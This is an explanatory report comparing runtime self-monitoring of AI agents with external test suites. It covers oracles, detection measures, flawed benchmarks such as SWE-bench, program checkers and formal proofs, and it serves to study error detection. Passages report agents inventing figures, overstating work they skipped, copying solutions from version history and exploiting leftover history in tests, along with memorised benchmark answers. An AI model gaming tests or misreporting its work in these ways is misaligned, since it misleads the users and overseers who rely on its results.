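# Self-monitoring and external test suites as ways of finding errors in AI agents

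## Two ways of looking for an agent's errors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. At each step, the model picks an action, such as opening a file or querying a database. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Companies use agents to write software and handle paperwork, and agents make mistakes at both. People can look for these mistakes with an external test suite, which runs the agent on cases whose right results they already know. They can also use self-monitoring, which attaches checks to the agent's real work, where nobody knows the right result yet. How many errors can self-monitoring find, and could it ever replace external tests?

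In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the model's input, calls the tools and keeps track of the run's state. They found that a content filter at the model's provider had ended 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no model had produced.

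A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final answer. Its *record* is whatever it leaves behind for someone to check. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), the record of each step holds the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action actually taken and what the environment returned. Anyone who hosts the model can add its internal states, the numbers it computes to produce each word. The final answer alone is a poor guide to what happened in the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports at the end that a flight is booked, when success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

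### Forty invoices and six faults

Suppose an agent receives 40 supplier invoices, and the accounts department asks it how much the company owes. Most of the invoices state an amount, but a few list only goods and quantities, so the agent has to look up the prices in a price list. The right answer is €61,880, including 19% value-added tax. Here are six ways the run could go wrong.

| Fault | What happens in the run | Sum reported |
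|---|---|---|
| Wrong addition | The agent has all 40 amounts right but loses a carry | €60,880 |
| Skipped invoice | The agent never opens an invoice for €1,190 | €60,690 |
| Invented figure | A file for €1,547 will not open, and the agent enters €1,250 | €61,583 |
| Endless loop | The agent tries to open the same file over and over | none |
| Outdated price list | The agent takes last year's list as current and prices goods worth €2,380 at €2,261 | €61,761 |
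| Misread request | The agent adds up net amounts, without the tax | €52,000 |

Five of the six errors end in a sum that looks reasonable, and researchers have seen errors similar to all six. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing down only the answer. Mishandled carries and misaligned digits made up 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Those models are from 2025, and an agent avoids these mistakes if it uses a calculator and enters the right list of numbers. Long lists also cause other errors. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) has a separate category for answers in which the model got every item right but combined them wrongly.

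An agent can skip work and still give a truthful report. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reviewing billing software reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four defects that the researchers had planted. Omitted transactions were also the most common error in agents' notes on accounting problems in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026). The same notes contained duplicates and invented entries, including a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

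An agent that cannot open a file can still report the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) therefore distinguishes fabricated answers from honest failures, in which the agent says that it could not get the data. The accounts department doesn't get the sum it needs in either case, but after an honest failure it knows the sum is missing.

Wang and colleagues found repeated steps in 33 of 95 failed runs. Acting on outdated information, as with the old price list, was a dominant failure in *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment in which conditions change during the task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents sometimes rely on an old observation when they should check again, and that telling them the time does not fix the problem. A mistake similar to the net-for-gross one appeared in *ClarEval* (2026), where coding agents received ambiguous instructions.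 When they had a single turn to respond, they most often failed by picking a likely reading and carrying on without asking, for example by taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows.

### Errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers have long distinguished mistakes inside a system from mistakes that reach its users. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as a departure of the delivered service from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. Many errors never cause a failure. If the agent copies €1,190 from the invoice into its notes as €1,910, the note contains an error, but there is no failure if the agent rereads the invoice and corrects the note. A failure occurs if the agent includes €1,910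 in the sum it sends to the accounts department.

An internal check can catch an error after it enters a run and before the run fails, and this gap seems to be wide. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure it, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the error to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of all 95 failed runs, before the failure, the record contained something that contradicted the error, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures should be read with some caution because a language model annotated the runs, no human checked its judgments, and contradictions are easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed. Still, they suggest that many errors leave traces early enough for a check to find them.

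Wang and colleagues recount a run that shows what such traces look like. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the observations it received during the run showed the mix-up.

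Other errors are harder to see because the model turns them into fluent text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system, describes a logging bug that stored an error page in place of the day's input. The model turned the page into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the user as a routine digest without triggering any detector.

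### Ground truth and the oracle problem

To call €60,690 wrong, somebody has to know that the answer should be €61,880. Software testers use the word *oracle* for any means of deciding whether a result is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). They define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a system's behaviour, but may give no verdict on some cases. They define *ground truth* as an ideal oracle that gives the right verdict in every case, and add that nobody can know it "in all but the most trivial cases". For an agent's task, ground truth means the right result, known independently of the agent.

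Real oracles fall short of the ideal in two ways. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a, and G(a) that a is right. The oracle is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is right. An oracle that accepts any sum within €500 of €61,880 is complete but unsound, because it accepts the invented figure. One that accepts only the exact characters "€61,880.00" is sound but incomplete, because it rejects "61,880 euros". Anthropic reports a real test that marked down 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991….

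The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. Elaine Weyuker addressed it in the early 1980s in work on what she called non-testable programs, whose output there is no practical way to check. People often write a program because they don't know the answer. She suggested independently writing a second program, which she called a pseudo-oracle, and comparing the two programs' outputs on the same input.

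Agents make the problem worse. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request may have many acceptable answers, so an oracle must accept legitimate variation and still detect real mistakes. A common solution is to judge the final result and ignore the steps the agent took to reach it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose oracle does this by comparing the database after the run with the one that a reference sequence of actions would have produced. The oracle also checks the agent's messages for required phrases. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task with 60 invoices, each labelled with whether a human should stop and review it, and 30% of the score depends on the share of bad invoices that the agent flags.

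### Which approach is the proactive one?

A *test suite* is a fixed set of tasks, each with its oracle. Somebody has to write the cases in advance, so the suite covers failures that people have foreseen or already met. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and looking for those failures in bug reports.

An *internal check* works on the record of a live run, with no right answer to compare it with. It can check this morning's 40 invoices, which are in no test suite, and may raise an alarm before the sum leads to a payment. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares finding errors after a run to reading an aircraft's black box, and finding them during the run to a cockpit alarm, which warns while there is still time to act. However, an alarm only indicates a possible error, and some errors provably cannot be detected by any internal check.

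Anthropic uses the labels the other way round. It calls the monitoring of live systems reactive, because problems reach users before the developers hear of them, and considers it an advantage of test suites that they run before release. Both usages make sense. A suite can catch failures before release, but only the types that somebody has already thought of. A check on live work can respond to a failure nobody has met before, but it is proactive only if it fires before the answer leaves the system, unlike a chart that somebody looks at the next morning.

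Internal checks also require some foresight, because somebody still decides what they look at. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs that carry out a task on their own, along with checks on the programs' assumptions. The researchers then changed the programs' surroundings and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its original score. When OpenAI's Codex wrote both, the checks missed 52% of the failures in one arcade game and 89% in a task of compiling daily reports, but caught all eight in a survival game. Evidence of the failures was mostly available. A general monitor that had learned the usual ranges from records of normal runs missed only 5% of the failures in the arcade game, although it also raised alarms over 69% of the changes that did the program no real harm.

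### What "self" can mean

"Self-monitoring" covers several different arrangements. The most literal is *self-assessment*, in which someone asks the model whether its work is right. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states to estimate whether something is wrong. It requires access to those states, which a company renting its model from a provider usually doesn't have.

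The remaining option is a program attached to the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built two kinds. A *drift monitor* is a statistical detector that learns what normal runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. It takes about 200 microseconds per step and never calls a language model. A *rule check* is a fixed test that recomputes the stated total from the tool results the run received. Dubey grants that internal states work better than these outside measurements for anyone who can read them, so the attached program is for people who cannot.

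This report groups an attached program with self-assessment and probes because all of them work from the run's record without ground truth. Calling the program part of the agent's "self" is a stretch, though, since the agent has little to do with it.

### Four measures

The *detection rate* is the share of faulty runs that a check flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that it flags. In a comparison with the rule check, Dubey's drift monitor had a detection rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 17%. Neither rate means much without the other, since a check that flags everything detects every fault. The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how rare faults are. If 50 runs in 1,000 are faulty, a monitor with Dubey's rates would flag 27 of them and about 160 sound ones, so only one alarm in seven would point to a real fault.

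Most checks produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Ten faulty and ten sound runs make 100 pairs, and if the faulty run has the higher score in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Dubey trained the monitor on one model's runs and applied it to another's, its AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance. When the monitor was trained from scratch on the second model's runs, its AUROC was 0.885.

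A monitor with a decent AUROC can still miss most failures. Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on 1,882 runs from another research group, but it detected only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

*Calibration error* applies to checks that give a probability, such as an agent that states how sure it is. It is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. If an agent claims 90% confidence on each of 100 runs and gets 70 right, the error is 20 percentage points. Where confidence varies, researchers usually group runs with similar confidence and average the groups' gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A well-calibrated agent can still be bad at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. An agent that is right 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence on every run has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and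 its confidence doesn't help the accounts department decide which sums to check.

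## What external test suites catch and miss

Before relying on the invoice agent, the accounts department could test it on old batches of invoices whose totals the bookkeepers have already settled. The suite would catch any of the six faults that occurred in such a batch, because none of them leads to the right sum. The hard parts are choosing batches that resemble next month's and writing an oracle that accepts every right answer and no wrong one.

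### How developers build a suite

Many suites for coding agents follow the pattern of SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to solve the problem by writing a *patch*, a change to the code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the patch must pass two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure means the patch has broken something else.

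Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. It also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to show that the task can be solved and that the oracle accepts the solution. A suite also needs some cases where the agent should hold back. Anthropic tests whether its chatbot searches the web when asked about the weather and whether it answers without searching when asked who founded Apple. The invoice suite could include a batch with an unreadable file, where the right response is to report that an amount is missing.

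Every run should start from the same state, with nothing left over from earlier runs. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of previous attempts. *SWE-bench Verified*, notes by the research group Epoch AI on running a later edition of SWE-bench, describes two precautions against this kind of cheating. The agent has no network access, and Epoch deletes all version history recorded after the problem report because that history contains the human solution.

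Test scores also depend on the hardware. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Keeping the test environment constant also hides some errors. If the invoice suite contains only one price list, the agent can't use an outdated one by mistake.

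A program, a second language model with written criteria, or a person can grade the agent's answers. Programs cost little to run and grade the same answer the same way every time, but they reject valid answers that the programmer didn't foresee. Language models handle open-ended answers better, though Anthropic advises checking their grades against those of human experts.

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so developers run each task repeatedly. Two common scores are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

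pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent trial, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). The lower figure is more relevant to the accounts department, because it intends to pay every sum the agent reports.

Small failure rates also add up within a single large task. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through a series of feature requests and checked the finished products with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would mean that about 52% of builds passed every plan (0.98^32), so the failures seem to cluster in some builds.

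### What a pass proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of all tasks. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this rule to plan its experiments and concludes that a claim of less than 1% damage takes a few hundred runs in each setting. Looser claims need fewer runs. By the exact formula in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 runs without a failure put the rate below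 5% with 90% confidence.

The suites of 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends starting with prove much less. A perfect score allows a failure rate of up to 14% with 20 tasks and about 6% with 50. Such suites are useful mainly because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Running one batch of invoices 300 times doesn't help much either, because it shows how reliably the agent handles that batch but little about how it handles others.

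The bound also holds only if the tests are drawn from the same population as the real work. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the work into types and weights the failure rate on each type by its share of real use. These shares make up the *operational profile*. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 0.5% of batches in which every invoice states an amount, and on 10% of batches that require the price list. If 10% of the batches in the suite require the price list, the expected failure rate on the suite is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. If 40% of real batches require it, the expected failure rate in real use is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.3%, about three times the suite's rate.

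Finally, the calculation assumes that the oracle's verdicts are correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests and *correct* only if it makes the software do what it is supposed to do. A perfect score on 300 tests limits only the rate of failures that the oracle can detect, and there may be failures it can't detect.

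### Tests that reject right work

The original SWE-bench had many faulty tests and vague task descriptions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described these as "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators". The 500 problems became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

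In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the same suite. It selected the 138 problems (27.6%) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

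The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because they were the most likely to reveal overly strict tests. That is about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because it skipped the problems that o3 reliably passed.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model named a parameter, `edit_only`, that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. All the models OpenAI probed, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce reference solutions or specific details of the text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and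 recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted five months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, reports a check of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and model attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken ones.

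OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. The examples in this table translate them into the invoice task.

| Flaw | Example in an invoice suite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test looks for a file name that the request never mentions | Rejects right work |
| Underspecified prompt | The test also expects a separate tax total, which nobody asked for | Rejects right work |
| Misleading prompt | The request asks for net amounts, but the test expects gross | Rejects right work |
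| Low-coverage test | The test only checks that the sum is above €50,000 | Passes wrong work |

A task's instructions and its test can contradict each other over a tiny detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space, while the hidden test required two.

Tests that reject correct work should make agents look worse than they are, but the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, about 23% of tasks had one of the three flaws that cause correct work to be rejected. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 77%, so models must have passed some tests that required things the prompt left out or contradicted. They may have guessed well or remembered the solution, and some had cheated. The Decoder reports that Artificial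 Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the suite in June because some models copied the solution from the project's version history.

### Tests that pass wrong work

The engineers named low test coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because a wrong answer that passes the tests looks like a success, so people are less likely to investigate it than a right answer that fails.

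Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such successes in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for parts of the code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that could get past the tests, and further tests to catch them. The strengthened suite rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put the agent in fifth place. In one task, the agent had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds to text.

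Some of the new tests were themselves faulty. Yu and colleagues found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference solution, and had to revise or remove them. Even without these 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches. Wu and colleagues review another study that suggests a firmer minimum. The researchers ran all of the projects' existing tests, not just the benchmark's selection, on 877 patches that had passed, and 68 (about 8%) failed. They also compared the patches' behaviour with that of the reference solutions and inspected 77 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right but couldn't decide on the other 51, possibly because a reference solution doesn't always make clear what the software was supposed to do.

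An oracle can also pass wrong work because of a software bug. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes one in τ-bench, the suite of customer service tasks whose oracle compares databases. The scoring function runs the reference solution in the run's database and leaves the result there. This is harmless if each run is scored once, but the study's harness scored each run again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, the agents' measured success rate was 94.3%, but the true rate was 65.5%.

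### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even after a patch passes a software project's tests, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, reviews it and decides whether to *merge* it into the official version. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 agent-written patches for 95 problems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from humans.

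The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy or stricter than the original ones. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate from about 35 percentage points to about 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

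Only some of these rejections were for errors, where a patch failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected other patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human developers usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The study covers a single suite, the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

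METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this by having them review 31 such patches for 27 problems, and they found valid work on only one. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests among problems that models often fail. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller.

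### Repairing and renewing suites

Even a flawed suite provides outside information that an agent's record may lack. If the agent mistakes last year's price list for the current one, its record may not contradict its answer, but the bookkeepers' total will. Tests that an agent writes for itself are less independent because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they can repeat the misreading that led to the faulty patch.

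A suite is also repeatable, so developers can compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Anthropic recommends collecting tasks that the agent has mastered in a *regression suite*, where the pass rate should be close to 100% and any drop suggests that something has broken. Suites have still missed declines that users noticed after a release. A faulty test doesn't distort the comparison if it wrongly rejects both versions, but faults don't always affect all agents equally. Correcting the τ-bench results lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

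Once developers find a flaw in a test suite, they can often fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite that asks agents to reproduce scientific results. After Anthropic corrected faults in the grading and used a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

AI models now help with this work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and setup, and asked them to look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a suite of data analysis tasks that nine experts had helped to check, the models found 12 defects that the suite's authors then confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring program checked for their names. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the problems that human experts had identified, for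 less than $15. Lenient oracles are again harder to catch. In an experiment described in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, a set of automatic checks caught 56 of 63 faults planted in scoring software, but none of the checks detected when the software accepted numbers too far from the correct values.

Several suites from 2026 guard against both kinds of mistake. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks and checked before release that every oracle scored the reference solution 1 and the untouched code 0. Nearly half of the tasks also came with control patches, including valid alternatives the oracle had to accept and lazy or deceptive ones it had to reject. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent adapts the tests to each submitted solution, which should reduce the number of valid answers that fail only because they use a different name from the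 one the tests expect. However, this makes the oracle depend on a model's judgment again.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores patches on whether a project could merge them, using a method that builds on maintainers' criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on the previous edition, so the new edition leaves more room to measure improvement. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has good reason to want realistic tests but also a stake in the results.

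Developers who renew a suite have to decide how much of it to publish. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with a record of how people checked the suite and what they found, and criticises OpenAI for not releasing its verdicts on individual tasks. But published tasks can end up in training data. Pigott keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private, and Catasta keeps nine of the 17 products private, so outsiders can't check those oracles. The accounts department could avoid some of this by building a suite from its own settled invoices, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data and resemble the department's real work more closely than a public suite does. But it would have to find the mistakes in its oracle by itself.

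## What can be checked without ground truth

The accounts department's test suite works because the bookkeepers already know the totals of old batches. Nobody knows the total of this morning's batch, so an internal check can use only the record of the run. Some errors are impossible to find from that record alone, but others are easy to find.

### When two situations leave the same record

In the price list example, the agent's run leaves the same record whether or not the list is outdated. If the supplier hasn't changed its prices since last year, the list in the department's folder is still valid and €61,761 is the right sum. If the supplier raised its prices in January and sent the new list to a colleague who never filed it, the right sum is €61,880. In both cases, the agent opens the same file, reads the same prices and reports €61,761.

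An internal check is a function that takes a record r and returns a verdict c(r). Since the record is the same in both versions of the morning, the verdict is too. If the verdict is "sound", the check misses the error in the version with the new prices, and if it is "faulty", the check raises a false alarm in the other version. This is true of any internal check, whether it is a rule check, a probe or the most capable language model.

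Randomizing the check doesn't help, because a check that flags the record with probability q flags the sound run and the faulty run equally often. Among runs with this record, its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Now suppose that 10% of such lists are outdated. Of 1,000 runs with this record, about 100 are wrong. The best an internal check can do is report a 10% risk for each run. This is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't indicate which 100 runs are affected. Flagging all 1,000 produces 900 false alarms, and flagging none misses 100 errors. More generally, if a share p(r) of the runs with record r are wrong, then any yes-or-no verdict on r is mistaken in at least

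min(p(r), 1 − p(r))

of those runs. The average of this quantity over all runs is the lowest error rate that any internal check can reach.

Even the 10% figure must come from comparing a sample of past lists with the suppliers' real prices, or from an assumption.

The argument applies only when the two records are identical, and often they aren't. The old list may have a year in its header, or another invoice in the batch may state the new price, and either gives evidence a check can use. The amount of evidence depends partly on the harness, which could also log when somebody last changed each file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar point about large software projects. No person or agent looks at every part of such a project, so reviewers can only use the evidence that the software around the agent has saved.

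A language model may also have learned in training that this supplier usually raises its prices in January, and so put the risk at 40% for a list it reads in February. This estimate is better, but the model still gives the same 40% to two February runs with the same record.

### Errors that contradict the record

Suppose an invoice states a net amount of €1,000, tax of €190 and a total of €1,190. Any two of these numbers determine the third. If the agent's notes give the total as €1,910, a check can find the error by adding €1,000 and €190, without knowing what the department owes.

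A record has *redundancy* when it holds two parts that must agree if the work is right, such as an invoice's line items and its total. If they disagree, one of them is certainly wrong, though the error may be the supplier's and not the agent's. Agreement doesn't prove the work is right, because some errors leave both parts consistent. For example, a supplier can bill for ten chairs, deliver nine, and still add up the invoice correctly.

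Redundancy can make checking an answer take much less computation than producing it. Suppose an agent compares what two orders of office supplies would cost at two suppliers. The first order is for one box of pens and two boxes of paper, and the second is for three boxes of pens and four of paper. One supplier charges €5 per box of pens and €7 per box of paper, and the other charges €6 and €8. The quantities form a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the prices form a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The costs are the matrix product AB, which has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The agent mistakenly reports a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

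The obvious check is to multiply A and B again, but this is slow for large matrices. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster one. It picks a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is the right product, the two results are the same for every r. A 2 by 2 example has only four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
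| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so a random one does so with probability 1/2. This is the worst case for matrices of any size. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say d in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is then

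d × r_j + (terms that don't depend on r_j).

If all the other entries of r are fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. At least half of all vectors therefore give a nonzero result and expose the error. A check that uses k independent random vectors misses a wrong product with probability at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

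Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes about 3 million, so 20 rounds take about 60 million. The check has to draw its vectors after the agent answers. If the agent knew beforehand that the only vector would be (1, 0), its wrong matrix would pass every time.

The check finds only errors in the multiplication. If B contains last year's prices, the costs in C will be wrong even if C is the exact product of A and B and therefore passes with every vector.

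### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a general theory. A *program checker* judges the output that some program P has produced for one input x. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts the output with high probability.
- If P's output for x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

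If P is correct on x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. Its guarantee therefore covers only the answer at hand, while a test suite is meant to certify the program in general. Blum and Kannan also want the checker to take much less time than the program. This rules out solving the problem again, which might repeat the same mistake.

A checker may run P on further inputs of its choice. One of Blum and Kannan's examples is deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. This can be hard for large networks. Suppose P reports that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the labels of that network and runs P to test whether the result is the same as G. If G and H differ, a correct program's answer always shows which one was picked.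 If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no information about the pick, so P contradicts its first answer with probability 1/2 in each round.

A grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, places program checking between verification, which is hard to do, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee. According to the description, designing a checker is only as hard as designing an algorithm for the problem.

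An agent's work often includes problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A program can easily confirm that a timetable has no clashes, even if finding the timetable took hours. But somebody first has to define exactly what makes an answer right. That is easy for a matrix product and much harder for a request to pick the most suitable job applicant.

### Proofs and specifications

An agent that writes software can also write a proof that the software does what it should. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It needs no test cases, but it needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the software must do. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models well because invented steps do no harm, since the proof checker rejects them and the agent has to try again.

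In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a type of work that used to take experts years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into specifications for the compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 test programs across the libraries, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them.

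The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, which testing could not do. There are about 18 quintillion possible 8-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the project, reports that they run to about 180 million lines.

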